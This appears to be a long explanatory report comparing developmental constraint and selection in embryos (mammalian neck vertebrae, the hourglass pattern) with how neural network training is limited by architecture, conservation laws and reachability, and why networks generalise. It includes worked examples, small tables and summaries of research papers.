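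### Mammals with a different number

Manatees and sloths are the only living mammals that normally have a number of neck vertebrae other than seven. Irma Varela-Lasheras and colleagues examined their skeletons for *Breaking evolutionary and pleiotropic constraints in mammals* (2011) and found many of the abnormalities that accompany neck ribs in dead human fetuses. Varela-Lasheras, Bakker and colleagues (2021) published a corrected list of specimens that includes three Hoffmann's two-toed sloths from one collection. Each sloth had five ordinary neck vertebrae and a sixth that was partly like a chest vertebra, and two of its neck vertebrae had fused.

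Varela-Lasheras and colleagues propose that these animals survive such defects because they move slowly and have very low metabolic rates. A stiff neck or a misshapen pelvis might kill an antelope but do little harm to a sloth. Galis adds that sloths and manatees rarely get cancer. *Breaking the constraint on the number of cervical vertebrae in mammals* extends the argument to lorises and pottos, slow-moving primates that often have neck ribs. Whales and dolphins regularly have them too, and Galis suggests that the water supports their skeletons. Neck ribs are also common in some breeds of dog and horse, perhaps because people look after animals that would die in the wild.

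These exceptions show that mammalian development can produce a working animal with a different number of neck vertebrae. If the explanation is right, they also show that the harm from the side effects depends on how an animal lives. The selection would then not be purely internal by Arthur's test of constancy across environments, although the defects arise inside the embryo.

However, this explanation was proposed after the exceptions were known, and only a few lineages have permanently changed the number. A stronger test would include all the sluggish mammals that have kept seven neck vertebrae. The cause of the rule is also disputed. *Homeotic transformations reflect departure from the mammalian ‘rule of seven’ cervical vertebrae* describes a rival proposal that the number became fixed as a by-product of the evolution of the muscular diaphragm that mammals use to breathe. That could also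 be a selective constraint, if embryos with a different number of neck vertebrae fail to form a working diaphragm.

Neck ribs can become common even when selection has not relaxed. *Extraordinary incidence of cervical ribs indicates vulnerable condition in Late Pleistocene mammoths* treats the many neck ribs of late mammoths as a sign that the population was in trouble, and *High incidence of cervical ribs indicates vulnerable condition* makes a similar case for woolly rhinoceroses. Genetic or environmental disturbances of early development cause neck ribs, so a struggling population may produce more of them. In that case *p(z)* has risen, whereas in sloths the proposed change is in *s(z)*.

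### The conserved middle of development

In the hourglass pattern, related embryos differ least midway through development, at the *phylotypic* stage. Burden, like Gould and Lewontin's argument about early development, seems to predict instead that the earliest stages should change least in evolution. At the phylotypic stage, a vertebrate embryo has a notochord, a tail bud and blocks of tissue along its back, and its main organs are starting to form. It also establishes its number of neck vertebrae around this time.

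In 2001, Galis and the mathematician Hans Metz, following the biologists Klaus Sander and Rudolf Raff, argued that harm spreads most easily in the middle stage. Earlier embryos have fewer parts to influence one another. Later embryos have many more parts, but most of the influences stay within a limb or an organ. In the middle stage, the beginnings of all the organs interact across the whole embryo, so a change to one tends to upset the others. Galis has since defended this explanation.

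Galis and Metz tested this with published experiments in which researchers exposed rodent embryos to harmful chemicals and other disturbances at different ages. Disturbances in the middle stage caused the most deaths and abnormalities, and the abnormalities affected many organs together. Galis and Metz inferred that mutations affecting this stage do arise, and that selection removes them.

Naoki Irie's group in Tokyo doubted the rodent data because deaths very early in a pregnancy are easy to miss. Their paper *Embryonic lethality is not sufficient to explain hourglass-like conservation of vertebrate embryos* used zebrafish, frogs and chickens, whose embryos develop in eggs outside the mother. The group exposed embryos of different ages to heat or to drugs that interfere with basic processes in cells. Zebrafish and frog embryos treated before or during *gastrulation*, when the embryo's cells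 rearrange into layers, died or developed severe deformities more often than untreated embryos. Treatment in the middle stage caused no significant increase. In chickens, treatment in the middle stage caused an increase, but no larger than the increase from treatment during gastrulation.

They also used ultraviolet light to cause mutations in young embryos and recorded when the embryos died. Among irradiated frogs, 14 of 169 (8.3%) died at a late point in gastrulation, compared with one of 111 and none of 109 at the two most conserved stages. But 7 of 93 unirradiated frogs (7.5%) died at the same point, so mutations caused by the light can explain few of the 14 deaths. The drug and heat experiments are stronger evidence against Galis and Metz, although the doses were high enough to kill or deform about half the embryos.

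Galis replies that early deaths have a different effect on evolution. The cells of a very young embryo are nearly identical and can replace one another. If a disturbance kills only a few of them, the rest make up the loss and the embryo develops normally, but if it kills too many, the embryo dies. In the middle stage, damage spreads and the embryo can't undo it. This account is reasonable for the first cell divisions but fits gastrulation less well, because the cells are by then becoming different from one another.

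The time of death also doesn't reliably show when development went wrong. The Amsterdam fetuses died after 14 weeks, long after their neck vertebrae had taken on their identities, so counting only deaths in the middle stage would miss all of them. *Internalized Evolutionary Inertia on Body Plan Evolution* argues that selection acts throughout development, so the effect of a disturbance has to include what happens to the whole organism later. In the heat and drug experiments, Irie's group counted severe deformities as well as deaths, but didn't follow the apparently healthy survivors into adulthood.

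### Does the middle stage vary less to begin with?

The alternative is that development produces less variation in the middle stage. A 2017 experiment on mutation accumulation lines of the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* provided some of the first evidence. The researchers measured how active each gene was throughout development in 20 lines and found that the lines differed least in the middle.

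Useful mutations had little chance to spread through these lines, so selection for new features in early and late embryos can't explain the result. But mutations that killed or sterilised a worm would still have disappeared. The experiment therefore can't show whether the middle stage varied little because few mutations altered it or because the mutations that altered it were unusually deadly.

Comparing embryos with nearly identical genes largely avoids this problem, since hardly any mutations are involved. Liu, Frochaux and colleagues (2020), in *Inter-embryo gene expression variability recapitulates the hourglass pattern of evo-devo*, compared genetically identical fruit fly embryos and found the same hourglass in how much their gene activity varied. Uchida, Shigenobu and colleagues (2022), a team that included Irie, compared gene activity in medaka, a small Japanese fish, in *Potential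 contribution of intrinsic developmental stability toward body plan conservation*. They raised same-sex siblings from a highly inbred line in the same conditions and compared 13 to 25 pairs at each of four stages. The siblings differed least at the two middle stages, as did fish from two wild populations in the same river system.

The differences between inbred siblings come mostly from accidents of development, like the differences between a fly's left and right wings, and offspring don't inherit them. The result bears on evolution only if a stage that absorbs accidents also absorbs mutations. Uchida, Takeda and colleagues (2023), in *Stability in gene expression and body-plan development leads to evolutionary conservation*, tested this by crossing the inbred medaka with a population that had separated from its ancestors about four million years earlier. After two more generations, the descendants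 carried many different mixtures of both populations' genes. They varied least at the same middle stage as the inbred fish. Genes whose activity varied little between the inbred siblings also tended to vary little among the descendants, with a correlation of about 0.4.

This makes low production more plausible, but selection may still have contributed. The genetic differences between the two populations had survived up to four million years of selection in the wild. If most mutations that disrupt the middle stage are lethal, neither population would have contributed many of them to the cross. New mutations would be a better test. The sample was also small, with five or six descendants at each stage.

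Galis argues on theoretical grounds that robustness, the ability of development to absorb mutations, can keep a stage the same for a while but not for hundreds of millions of years. Mutations with no visible effect escape selection, so they accumulate. When conditions or other genes change, some of these mutations may start to have effects, and the population may then have more variation available than before. Galis also notes that small changes in the genes organising a fly's segments at this stage have drastic effects, which is hard to reconcile with a very robust system.

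Both explanations may be partly right, because development might absorb small disturbances and fail badly under larger ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 embryos carry a mutation that could alter the middle stage.

| | Embryos altered | Altered embryos that survive | Share of all survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development absorbs 90% of the mutations, and no embryo dies | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| Development absorbs none, and 90% of altered embryos die | 1,000 | 100 | 1.1% |
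| Development absorbs 90%, and 90% of altered embryos die | 100 | 10 | 0.1% |

The first two cases are hard to tell apart by studying only the survivors. Measuring variation among inbred siblings gives only part of the information, as does counting deaths without knowing how many embryos each mutation altered.

In *A cellular basis for the hourglass pattern in vertebrate embryogenesis*, Damatac, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the pattern in the embryo's cells. They used measurements of gene activity in individual cells of mouse and zebrafish embryos to reconstruct how each cell type develops. Most cell types, though not blood or liver cells, showed an hourglass pattern of their own. Cells in the middle stage also used an unusually large proportion of genes that are active in many other cell types and at many other times.

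A mutation in a widely used gene could do harm in many places, as Galis's explanation requires. But Uchida and colleagues found that the activity of these genes also varies less between inbred siblings. The abundance of widely used genes in the middle stage is therefore compatible with both explanations, and Damatac and colleagues say it is still unclear how these genes limit change.

Their finding of two conserved periods does affect how to read the earlier experiments. The evolutionarily oldest genes were most active at the *pharyngula* stage, which zebrafish reach about 24 hours after fertilisation and which Irie's group had treated as the conserved one. But gene activity in mice and zebrafish was most similar at the *neurula* stage, when the nervous system begins to form, about ten hours after fertilisation in zebrafish. In the 2018 ultraviolet experiment, the zebrafish died between roughly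 five and 12 hours after fertilisation. None died in the pharyngula stage, which counted against Galis and Metz's explanation. But if the neurula stage is the more conserved of the two, some of the deaths fell within the period that their explanation concerns.

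## What corresponds to production and selection when a neural network is trained?

Biologists can examine only a few fish embryos, and from these they have to infer which mutations might disturb an embryo. When a neural network is trained, a researcher can save all of its parameters at every step, then repeat the run from the same starting point with one thing changed. This should make it easier to find out whether a solution is missing because training never produces it or because it is produced but performs badly. But that depends on what counts as production and selection in training.

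### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function that computes an output from an input and a set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. The *architecture* is the formula that combines the input with the parameters. It usually consists of *layers*, each of which works on the output of the one before. For example, a very small network might have two layers with one parameter each. The first layer multiplies the input *x* by *a*, and the second multiplies the result by *b*, so the output is *abx*. A particular choice of parameter values, such as *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, is a *setting*, written (2, 0).

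The *loss* is a number that measures how badly a setting does on a set of data. If the data consist of one example, in which an input of 1 should give an output of 1, a suitable loss is (*ab* − 1)²/2. It is zero when the output is 1 and grows as the output moves away from 1.

Training starts from parameter values that are usually random, and an *optimizer* changes them to reduce the loss. Most optimizers are versions of *gradient descent*. At each step, the method computes, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. It then subtracts from each parameter its rate, multiplied by a chosen *step size*. The rates together are called the *gradient*.

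### Three limits on what training can yield

A network's architecture rules out some functions. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) defines a network's function space as the set of all functions its settings can express. The small network's function space contains only straight lines through the origin, so no optimizer, starting point or loss will make it compute *x*².

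The architecture can express other functions, but few settings produce them. If *a* and *b* are each picked at random between −2 and 2, their product will be within 0.1 of zero about 12% of the time, within 0.1 of 1 about 3.5% of the time, and within 0.1 of 3.5 only 0.3% of the time. Products near 3.5 are rarer than products near zero because they require both numbers to be large, while one small number can be enough to bring the product near zero.

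An optimizer may also be unable to get from its starting point to a setting that would do well. The settings it can get to are its *reachable set*, which depends on the optimizer and the starting point as well as the architecture.

The loss, by contrast, ranks settings by how well they fit the data. It gives (1, 1) a perfect score whether or not training reaches it. This suggests a comparison, not taken from the literature, in which the three limits correspond to generative constraint and the loss to fitness (low loss means high fitness). The comparison works well for functions that the architecture cannot express, which resemble forms that development never produces. It also works for functions that few settings express, which resemble RNA shapes that few sequences fold into. Reachability is harder to classify because gradient descent uses the loss to choose its path.

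### A network with two parameters

The small network shows how a starting point can limit what gradient descent finds. The loss (*ab* − 1)²/2 is zero wherever *ab* = 1, for example at (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1). As *a* increases, the loss changes at the rate (*ab* − 1)*b*, and as *b* increases, it changes at the rate (*ab* − 1)*a*. If the steps are so small that training is effectively continuous, which mathematicians call *gradient flow*, the parameters change over time as follows:

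d*a*/d*t* = −(*ab* − 1)*b*

d*b*/d*t* = −(*ab* − 1)*a*

Now consider the quantity *a*² − *b*². Its rate of change is

2*a* × d*a*/d*t* − 2*b* × d*b*/d*t* = −2*ab*(*ab* − 1) + 2*ab*(*ab* − 1) = 0

So *a*² − *b*² keeps its starting value throughout training, which confines the network to a single curve.

From (2, 0), gradient flow keeps *a*² − *b*² at 4. Training ends where *ab* = 1, so *b* = 1/*a* and *a*² − 1/*a*² = 4. Then *a*² = 2 + √5, and training ends at about (2.058, 0.486). Gradient flow can't reach (1, 1) from this start because *a*² − *b*² is zero there. At (−2.058, −0.486), *a*² − *b*² is also 4, but gradient flow can't reach that point because *a* would have to pass through zero, where *a*² − *b*² can't be positive.

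This limit does no harm, because all settings with *ab* = 1 compute the same function, which is the one the network should learn. A restriction on settings rules out a function only if it excludes every setting that computes that function.

Starting at (1, −1) is more troublesome. The loss there is 2, and *a*² − *b*² is zero. The two parameters shrink in magnitude at the same rate, so *b* always equals −*a*, and the network approaches (0, 0). The loss there is 0.5, but both rates in the gradient are zero, so training stops. The perfect settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also have *a*² − *b*² = 0, but the only route to them along the permitted lines passes through (0, 0).

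| Start | *a*² − *b*² | End | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | (2.058, 0.486) | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, −0.99) | 0.0199 | (1.005, 0.995) | 0 |

In the last row, changing one parameter by 0.01 is enough for training to escape the trap and reach a perfect solution. At (0, 0) itself, half of all small random changes lower the loss, because *ab* becomes positive whenever *a* and *b* change in the same direction.

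But the randomness has to affect the parameters directly. Larger steps keep the network on the line *b* = −*a*, and so does *stochastic gradient descent*, which uses a random part of the data at each step. Whatever the data, the gradient changes *a* in proportion to *b*, and *b* in proportion to *a*, by the same factor, so if the two start out equal and opposite, they stay that way. An optimizer that made small random changes and kept the improvements would leave the line almost at once, even with the same architecture, starting point and loss, so this limit depends on the optimizer.

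It also depends on the loss. If the right output were −1, then (1, −1) would be perfect from the start, and a network starting at (1, 1) would get stuck at (0, 0). The architecture and the optimizer alone keep *a*² − *b*² constant, which confines training to a curve, but the data determine where along that curve training stops.

### Conserved quantities in larger networks

*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) uses the same two-parameter network for its first example of a *conservation law*, defined as a function of the parameters that gradient flow keeps constant whatever the training data. The law arises here because doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves the output unchanged. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so it has no component along a direction in which the loss doesn't change.

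Noether's theorem makes a similar connection in physics, deriving a conserved quantity from every continuous symmetry of a physical system. The connection is looser in training. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that independent conservation laws always imply independent symmetries, but not the reverse. In one example, each parameter of the small network becomes a two-by-two table of numbers, and the resulting network has four independent symmetries but only three independent conservation laws.

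Conserved quantities can create traps that are much less exceptional than the line *b* = −*a*. *ReLU* units are a common component of networks. Such a unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by an incoming weight, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. (A weight is a parameter that multiplies a signal.) In a network with one layer of these units and a single output, gradient flow conserves the following quantity for each unit:

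sum of the squared incoming weights − squared outgoing weight

Suppose this is −0.1 for some unit. The squared outgoing weight is then always at least 0.1, so the outgoing weight can never be zero, and if it starts positive, it stays positive.

Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, tested this by training a network of two ReLU units to learn the function −(*x*₁ + *x*₂) from 8,000 examples with inputs between 0 and 1. The architecture can express this function, since one unit with incoming weights of 1 and an outgoing weight of −1 is enough. But when both units started with a positive outgoing weight and a conserved quantity of −0.1, training failed because the network's output could never be negative, while all the correct outputs were negative. When the second unit's conserved quantity was +0.1 instead, its outgoing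 weight changed sign and the network learned the task.

The same team then trained networks with two to nine units to classify breast cancer data, using 100 random starts for each combination of network size and number of unrestricted units, which are free to change sign. The average loss on new data was lower when more units were unrestricted, and it depended on the number of these units rather than their share of the network. With the usual methods of choosing a starting point, restricted units are very unlikely in networks with many inputs and many units, so the trap is mainly a problem for small networks.

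*Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks with a single layer of GELU or SiLU units, smoother relatives of ReLU, have no conservation laws. Networks with SwiGLU units, which many language models use, do have them, and so does *attention*, the component that lets a language model combine information from different words.

Real optimizers also take finite steps, which conserve these quantities only approximately. In the small network, a step of size *h* multiplies *a*² − *b*² by 1 − *h*²(*ab* − 1)². Starting from (2, 0) with steps of 0.1, training ends with *a*² − *b*² at about 3.94 instead of 4. For stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size, the expected drift is in theory at most proportional to the number of steps times the square of the step size. Tran and colleagues measured the drift in image and language networks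 and found that it grew with the step size as predicted. Other optimizers can have different conservation laws. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) derives some for training with *momentum*, in which each step partly continues the previous one.

### Where the comparison fails

A biological population contains many variants at once, but a run of gradient descent has only one setting of the network's parameters at a time, which it modifies instead of discarding. There are no variants to count before and after selection, so production, *p(z)*, and survival, *s(z)*, have no obvious values.

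The loss also has two roles. It measures how good each setting is, and in gradient descent it determines the direction of every step, so it helps produce the settings it is used to evaluate. Mutations, by contrast, arise independently of what an organism needs. At (2, 0), for example, the first step of gradient descent always increases *b*, because that lowers the loss, while random mutation would decrease *b* as often as increase it.

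This difference matters less when the steps are small. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a procedure that changes all the parameters of a single network at random. The procedure keeps any change that doesn't raise the loss. It keeps a change that raises the loss by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), so a larger β makes it less likely to keep such changes. They proved that for very small changes, the network follows gradient descent with added random noise, which cancels out when averaged over many runs. Blind variation followed by selective retention can therefore have the same average effect as computing the gradient, even without a population.

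However, the average can hide how individual networks behave. If many networks start at (1, −1) and follow this procedure with small mutations and a strict β, about half will end near (1, 1) and half near (−1, −1). The average of their parameters will be close to (0, 0), where gradient descent stops, although none of the networks is stuck there.

Another way to save the comparison is to match a setting with a population's average instead of a single organism. Grimmer (2026) notes in *Direct From Darwin* that the standard equation for how selection changes a population's average traits already describes movement up a fitness gradient. He shows that stochastic gradient descent, with a suitable form of noise, can simulate an evolving asexual population. Adam, a widely used optimizer, has to be modified first. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023) had already shown a similar equivalence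 for one class of evolutionary algorithms. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) proposes one general equation for natural selection and many learning algorithms. In this equation, a force such as selection or the slope of the loss is multiplied by a factor that sets how strongly the system responds in each direction.

Applied to the small network, this version of the comparison gives production and selection separate places. Under gradient flow, the output *ab* changes at the rate

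(*a*² + *b*²) × (1 − *ab*)

This has the same form as the breeder's equation, which multiplies heritable variation by the strength of selection. The first factor, *a*² + *b*², is how much the output varies when the parameters vary slightly. The second, 1 − *ab*, is how strongly the loss favours a higher output. Changing each parameter by 0.1 changes the output by about 0.2 at (2, 0), but by only 0.01 at (0, 0). Selection is equally strong at both points, since 1 − *ab* is 1 at each, so the network at (0, 0) is stuck because its output varies too little. This interpretation of the trap is also this report's own proposal.

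In the best-known published comparison between evolution and learning, *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue that learning theory can explain how evolution makes use of past experience. *Evolutionary Connectionism* likewise equates selection on how development is organised with a form of learning from rewards. Both papers are about a developmental system that learns over many generations, not about the training of a neural network.

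Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated such a system in *How evolution learns to generalise*. Genes regulated one another's activity, and the strengths of these interactions evolved much as a neural network's weights change in training. The population experienced three environments in turn, each favouring a different pattern of gene activity from a family of eight. The researchers then fixed the evolved interactions, started development from random gene activity and counted the resulting patterns. When the environments had changed at a moderate rate, development produced the three favoured patterns and, less often, three others from the family that selection had never favoured. When connections between genes also reduced fitness, so that evolution kept only a few, development produced all eight.

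In these simulations, past selection shaped what development later produced, as in the mammal whose four legs came to vary together. The trained weights correspond to a way of developing, and the patterns correspond to organisms. The results of Kouvaris and colleagues don't directly support a different comparison, in which each setting of the weights is treated as a variant.

### Selection among whole networks

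Procedures that create many networks and keep only some are a closer match to biological selection. The simplest is to choose settings at random, without any training, and keep those with a low loss. The share of random settings that express a function is then its production, and the chance of keeping such a setting is its survival. The formula from embryos applies unchanged. Suppose *a* and *b* are again random numbers between −2 and 2, and outputs near 1 and near 3.5 fit the data equally well. About 91% of the networks kept will have an output near 1, because random choice produces them ten times as often.

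Researchers have compared random sampling of this kind with gradient descent to see whether the two favour the same functions. As a model of evolution, random sampling has the weakness that it covers only one generation. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, the computer scientist Rudy Arthur (2026; not the zoologist Wallace Arthur) requires three things of a cumulative process: random variation, states that last for different lengths of time, and enough continuity for each state to build on the previous one. Random search lacks this continuity. At one guess per second, random search would take about 10²⁵ years to find a particular sequence of 23 letters, whereas a process that keeps each correct letter would take about ten minutes. Arthur counts neural networks among his examples of cumulative selection.

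Many practitioners train several networks from different random starts and keep the one that does best. Training corresponds to development, and the choice among finished networks corresponds to selection. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 runs of a small ReLU network get stuck. If the finished networks are the variants, training produces a good one 70% of the time, and discarding the 30% that got stuck is selection.

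As with embryos, the figures depend on when counting begins. If each starting point counts as a variant, as each fertilised egg does for Fusco, then 1,000 variants existed and 300 of them failed during development.

### What internal selection would be

Suppose that a random change to an early layer multiplies some of the signals passed to later layers by ten and reverses the sign of others. The later layers still respond as they did to the old signals, so the output will probably be wrong whatever the task. Such a change would be the counterpart of an embryo whose parts do not fit together. This extension of the comparison is proposed here, and it needs a test that distinguishes such a change from one that merely suits some data badly.

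Wallace Arthur's criterion of constancy can be applied to neural networks by using data sets in place of environments. A researcher could change a language model that does well on several kinds of text and measure how much the loss rises on each. Comparing differences in loss makes sense because, under the rule Whitelam and colleagues analysed, the chance of keeping a change depends on the difference. The figures below are invented and use β = 1.

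| | English news | French novels | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the original model | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Loss after a change that scrambles an early layer | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Chance of keeping that change | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Loss after a change that affects only French words | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Chance of keeping that change | 100% | 2.7% | 100% |

The scrambled layer has a flat profile and the loss of French has a steep one. Real changes would probably fall between the two, which is also what Arthur came to expect of changes in organisms.

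No profile can be flat across all possible data. If a researcher records the outputs of any network, however badly scrambled, and uses them as the right answers, that network's loss on the resulting data set is zero. In the two-parameter network, for example, every value of *ab* is correct for some data. Caponi's cave, in which flies with badly joined wings do better than others, may not exist, but a data set that favors a given scrambled network always does. The criterion is therefore useful only if the researcher first specifies which data sets count, such as ordinary text in several languages.

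As with organisms, a flat profile doesn't identify the cause, since a change that erased the input would also do harm everywhere. To test whether poor coordination caused the harm, the researcher could adjust the later layers to match the altered early one. ReLU networks allow an exact version of this test. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten changes what the network computes, but dividing its outgoing weights by ten restores the original function. If such an adjustment repairs the damage, the cause was a mismatch between layers, as with Fusco's two genes. If the early layer has instead erased information the task requires, adjusting the layers that depend on it can't recover that information.

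Gradient descent with small steps should seldom produce such mismatches, because the change it makes to each layer depends on the current state of the others. In the small network, the rate for *a* is (*ab* − 1)*b*, which includes *b*. Random changes to the weights don't depend on the other layers in this way, and neither does replacing a layer with one from a separately trained network. A researcher would be most likely to find a counterpart of internal selection in those two cases.

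## Is it reachability or loss that decides which solution a network learns?

A network trained to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones may get all 10,000 training images right. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label 100 new images, and a large network has parameter settings that produce practically any of these labellings while still getting the training images right. Only about one labelling in 10²⁵ has three errors or fewer. Yet when Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, 2020) trained such a network with stochastic gradient descent, it labelled about 98 of the 100 new images correctly on average.

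A network *generalises* if it does well on examples outside its training data. The number of training errors can't explain why networks generalise, because it is zero for every setting of the weights that fits the training data, including settings that generalise badly. One possible explanation is that most settings that fit the data also generalise, so almost any training method that fits the data would find one that does. The architecture would then be responsible, since it determines how many settings produce each function. Another possible explanation is that gradient descent, from the usual starting points, reaches settings that generalise unusually well and misses those that generalise badly.

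### The random-sampling model

The first explanation has an exact version. Let *P(f)* be the probability that a network with random parameters computes the function *f*. (Two networks count as computing the same function if they give the same answers on all the training and test examples.) Now discard every random network that gets any training example wrong. Among those that remain,

share of *f* = *P(f)* × *fit(f)* ÷ (the sum of *P* × *fit* over all functions)

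where *fit(f)* is 1 if *f* gets every training example right and 0 if it doesn't. This is Bayes' rule, with *P(f)* as the prior probability. According to the *random-sampling model*, gradient descent arrives at each function about as often as this formula predicts.

The formula is again production, *P(f)*, times survival, *fit(f)*, with survival now all or none. Suppose that a million random networks include the following.

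| Function | Networks | Fits the training data? | Share of the networks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 999 | Yes | 99.9% |
| Complicated | 1 | Yes | 0.1% |
| Very simple | 50,000 | No | 0% |

The very simple function is missing from the networks that were kept because it doesn't fit the data. The simple function and the complicated one both fit perfectly, so the simple one is 999 times as common only because it is produced more often.

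*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximation that shows how the balance changes with more data. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs gets *m* randomly chosen examples right with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, so its average share is roughly proportional to *P(f)* × (1 − ε)ᵐ, where *P(f)* is the probability that a random network expresses it. A function with 10% errors gets 64 random examples all right about once in 850 tries. If random networks express it 1,000 times as often as the correct function, it is still slightly more likely to be the result. With 100 examples, the correct function is about 38 times as likely. How often random networks express a function therefore matters most when data are scarce.

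### What random networks compute

The model explains generalisation only if random networks tend to compute the kinds of function that real tasks require. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis tested this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), using a network small enough to count its functions. (Louis had earlier simulated RNA evolution with Schaper.) The network had two layers of 40 ReLU units, and took seven binary inputs and gave one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and the network could express almost all of them.

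The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings and counted how often each function appeared. A few functions appeared very often and most never appeared. The *r*th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7*r*), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the most common function appears about 1% of the time. If the formula holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of this size can't confirm the whole range, because any particular function much rarer than one in ten billion would probably not appear.

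Every function with a high probability was simple. The researchers measured simplicity by writing each function's 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and estimating how far the string could be compressed. A string of 128 zeros, for example, compresses far more than a patternless one. Drawing the parameters from different distributions made very little difference.

One reason for this bias is that simple functions leave most of a large network's parameters free to vary. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) uses this idea in a proof. If a small network can compute a function, a larger one can compute it by using a few of its units and giving the rest almost no weight, so the other units' own parameters hardly matter. As a simplified example, suppose a network has 100 parameters, each with ten possible values. A function that fixes 20 of them leaves 80 free, so 10⁸⁰ settings compute it,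 while a function that fixes 90 leaves only 10¹⁰ settings.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also used an existing theorem to connect production with generalisation. Let *P* be the chance that a random network gets all *m* training examples right. For networks chosen according to the random-sampling model, the average error on new examples satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/*P*) + ln(2*m*/δ)] ÷ (*m* − 1)

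If random networks sorted 10,000 examples into two classes by coin toss, *P* would be 2 to the power of −10,000. With δ set to 0.05, the theorem would then limit the error to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. If *P* were instead *e* to the power of −1,000, which is still tiny but far larger, the error would be at most 9.6%.

So a bias in production can be enough for good generalisation if gradient descent samples the parameter settings that fit the data roughly evenly. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed this so that they could apply the theorem to ordinary training. The bias also has to suit the task. Their small network generalised worse as the function it had to learn became more complicated, and did poorly on random functions. They suggest that networks succeed on real data because real data are mostly highly structured.

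### Does gradient descent find the same functions?

In 2020, Mingard and colleagues tested the assumption about gradient descent directly. Their main network had two layers of 1,024 ReLU units. They trained it a million times, from a new random start each time, to classify the 10,000 digits as odd or even, and stopped each run as soon as the network made no training errors. They then counted how often each labelling of the 100 test images occurred.

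Drawing random networks until one fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so the researchers used a *Gaussian process*, which describes what random networks compute as their layers become infinitely wide. This let them directly sample outputs that match the training data, and they drew a million samples.

The two methods mostly produced the same functions. The same few tens of labellings, out of 10³⁰, accounted for 90% of the results from each method, and the two probabilities of a given labelling typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was slightly higher for stochastic gradient descent (1.88%) than for random sampling among functions that fit (1.61%). The team found similar agreement for other optimizers, including Adam and Adagrad, and for other tasks, such as classifying pictures of clothes and judging whether film reviews were positive. They concluded that gradient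 descent isn't the main reason networks generalise, although the choice of optimizer causes small, measurable differences.

The agreement is impressive, but the team also found that some test images were much more likely than others to cause errors, and that errors on different images were roughly independent. Much of the agreement may therefore arise because both methods had trouble with the same few badly written digits, as almost any good classifier might.

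The test of fit in this comparison was also stricter than the formula's 1 or 0. The random networks' outputs on the training images had to be close to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, so a network that only just classified the images correctly would not have counted. The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, so we can't use it to predict what random sampling would do in a narrow one.

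### Training by guesswork

Random sampling can find real networks that fit the training examples if there are few enough examples. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a procedure they called *guess-and-check*. They drew all the parameters at random, tested the network on the training examples, and repeated this until a network got every one right. The procedure uses no gradient and follows no path through parameter space, so only the architecture and the range the parameters are drawn from can favour one fitting function over another.

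According to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the network was LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 parameters, and it had to tell apart two kinds of image given two to 32 examples. There had to be few examples because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. If a random network had an even chance of getting each image right, it would take about 65,000 guesses on average to fit 16 images and over four billion to fit 32.

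Chiang and colleagues first confirmed that bad solutions existed by finding settings that fitted the training images but misclassified all 10,000 test images. Guess-and-check did nothing deliberate to avoid such settings, yet its test accuracy was comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent. The researchers proposed the *volume hypothesis*, that the settings that generalise take up far more of the parameter space than those that fit the training data but don't generalise.

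*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the result to how a network's parameters determine its function, and calls the phrase "loss landscapes" slightly misleading. The result held when the researchers swapped one common loss for another, but not when they used an architecture with no bias towards simple functions. In terms of the random-sampling model, the result depends on *P(f)* and hardly at all on which loss defines a good fit.

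But Chiang and colleagues found this match between guess-and-check and gradient descent by comparing only networks with similar losses. They also had to rescale the losses first, because multiplying the weights of a ReLU network by a large number can bring its loss close to zero without changing any of its answers. According to the slides, gradient descent would do "much much better" if one compared all the networks together, without grouping them by loss.

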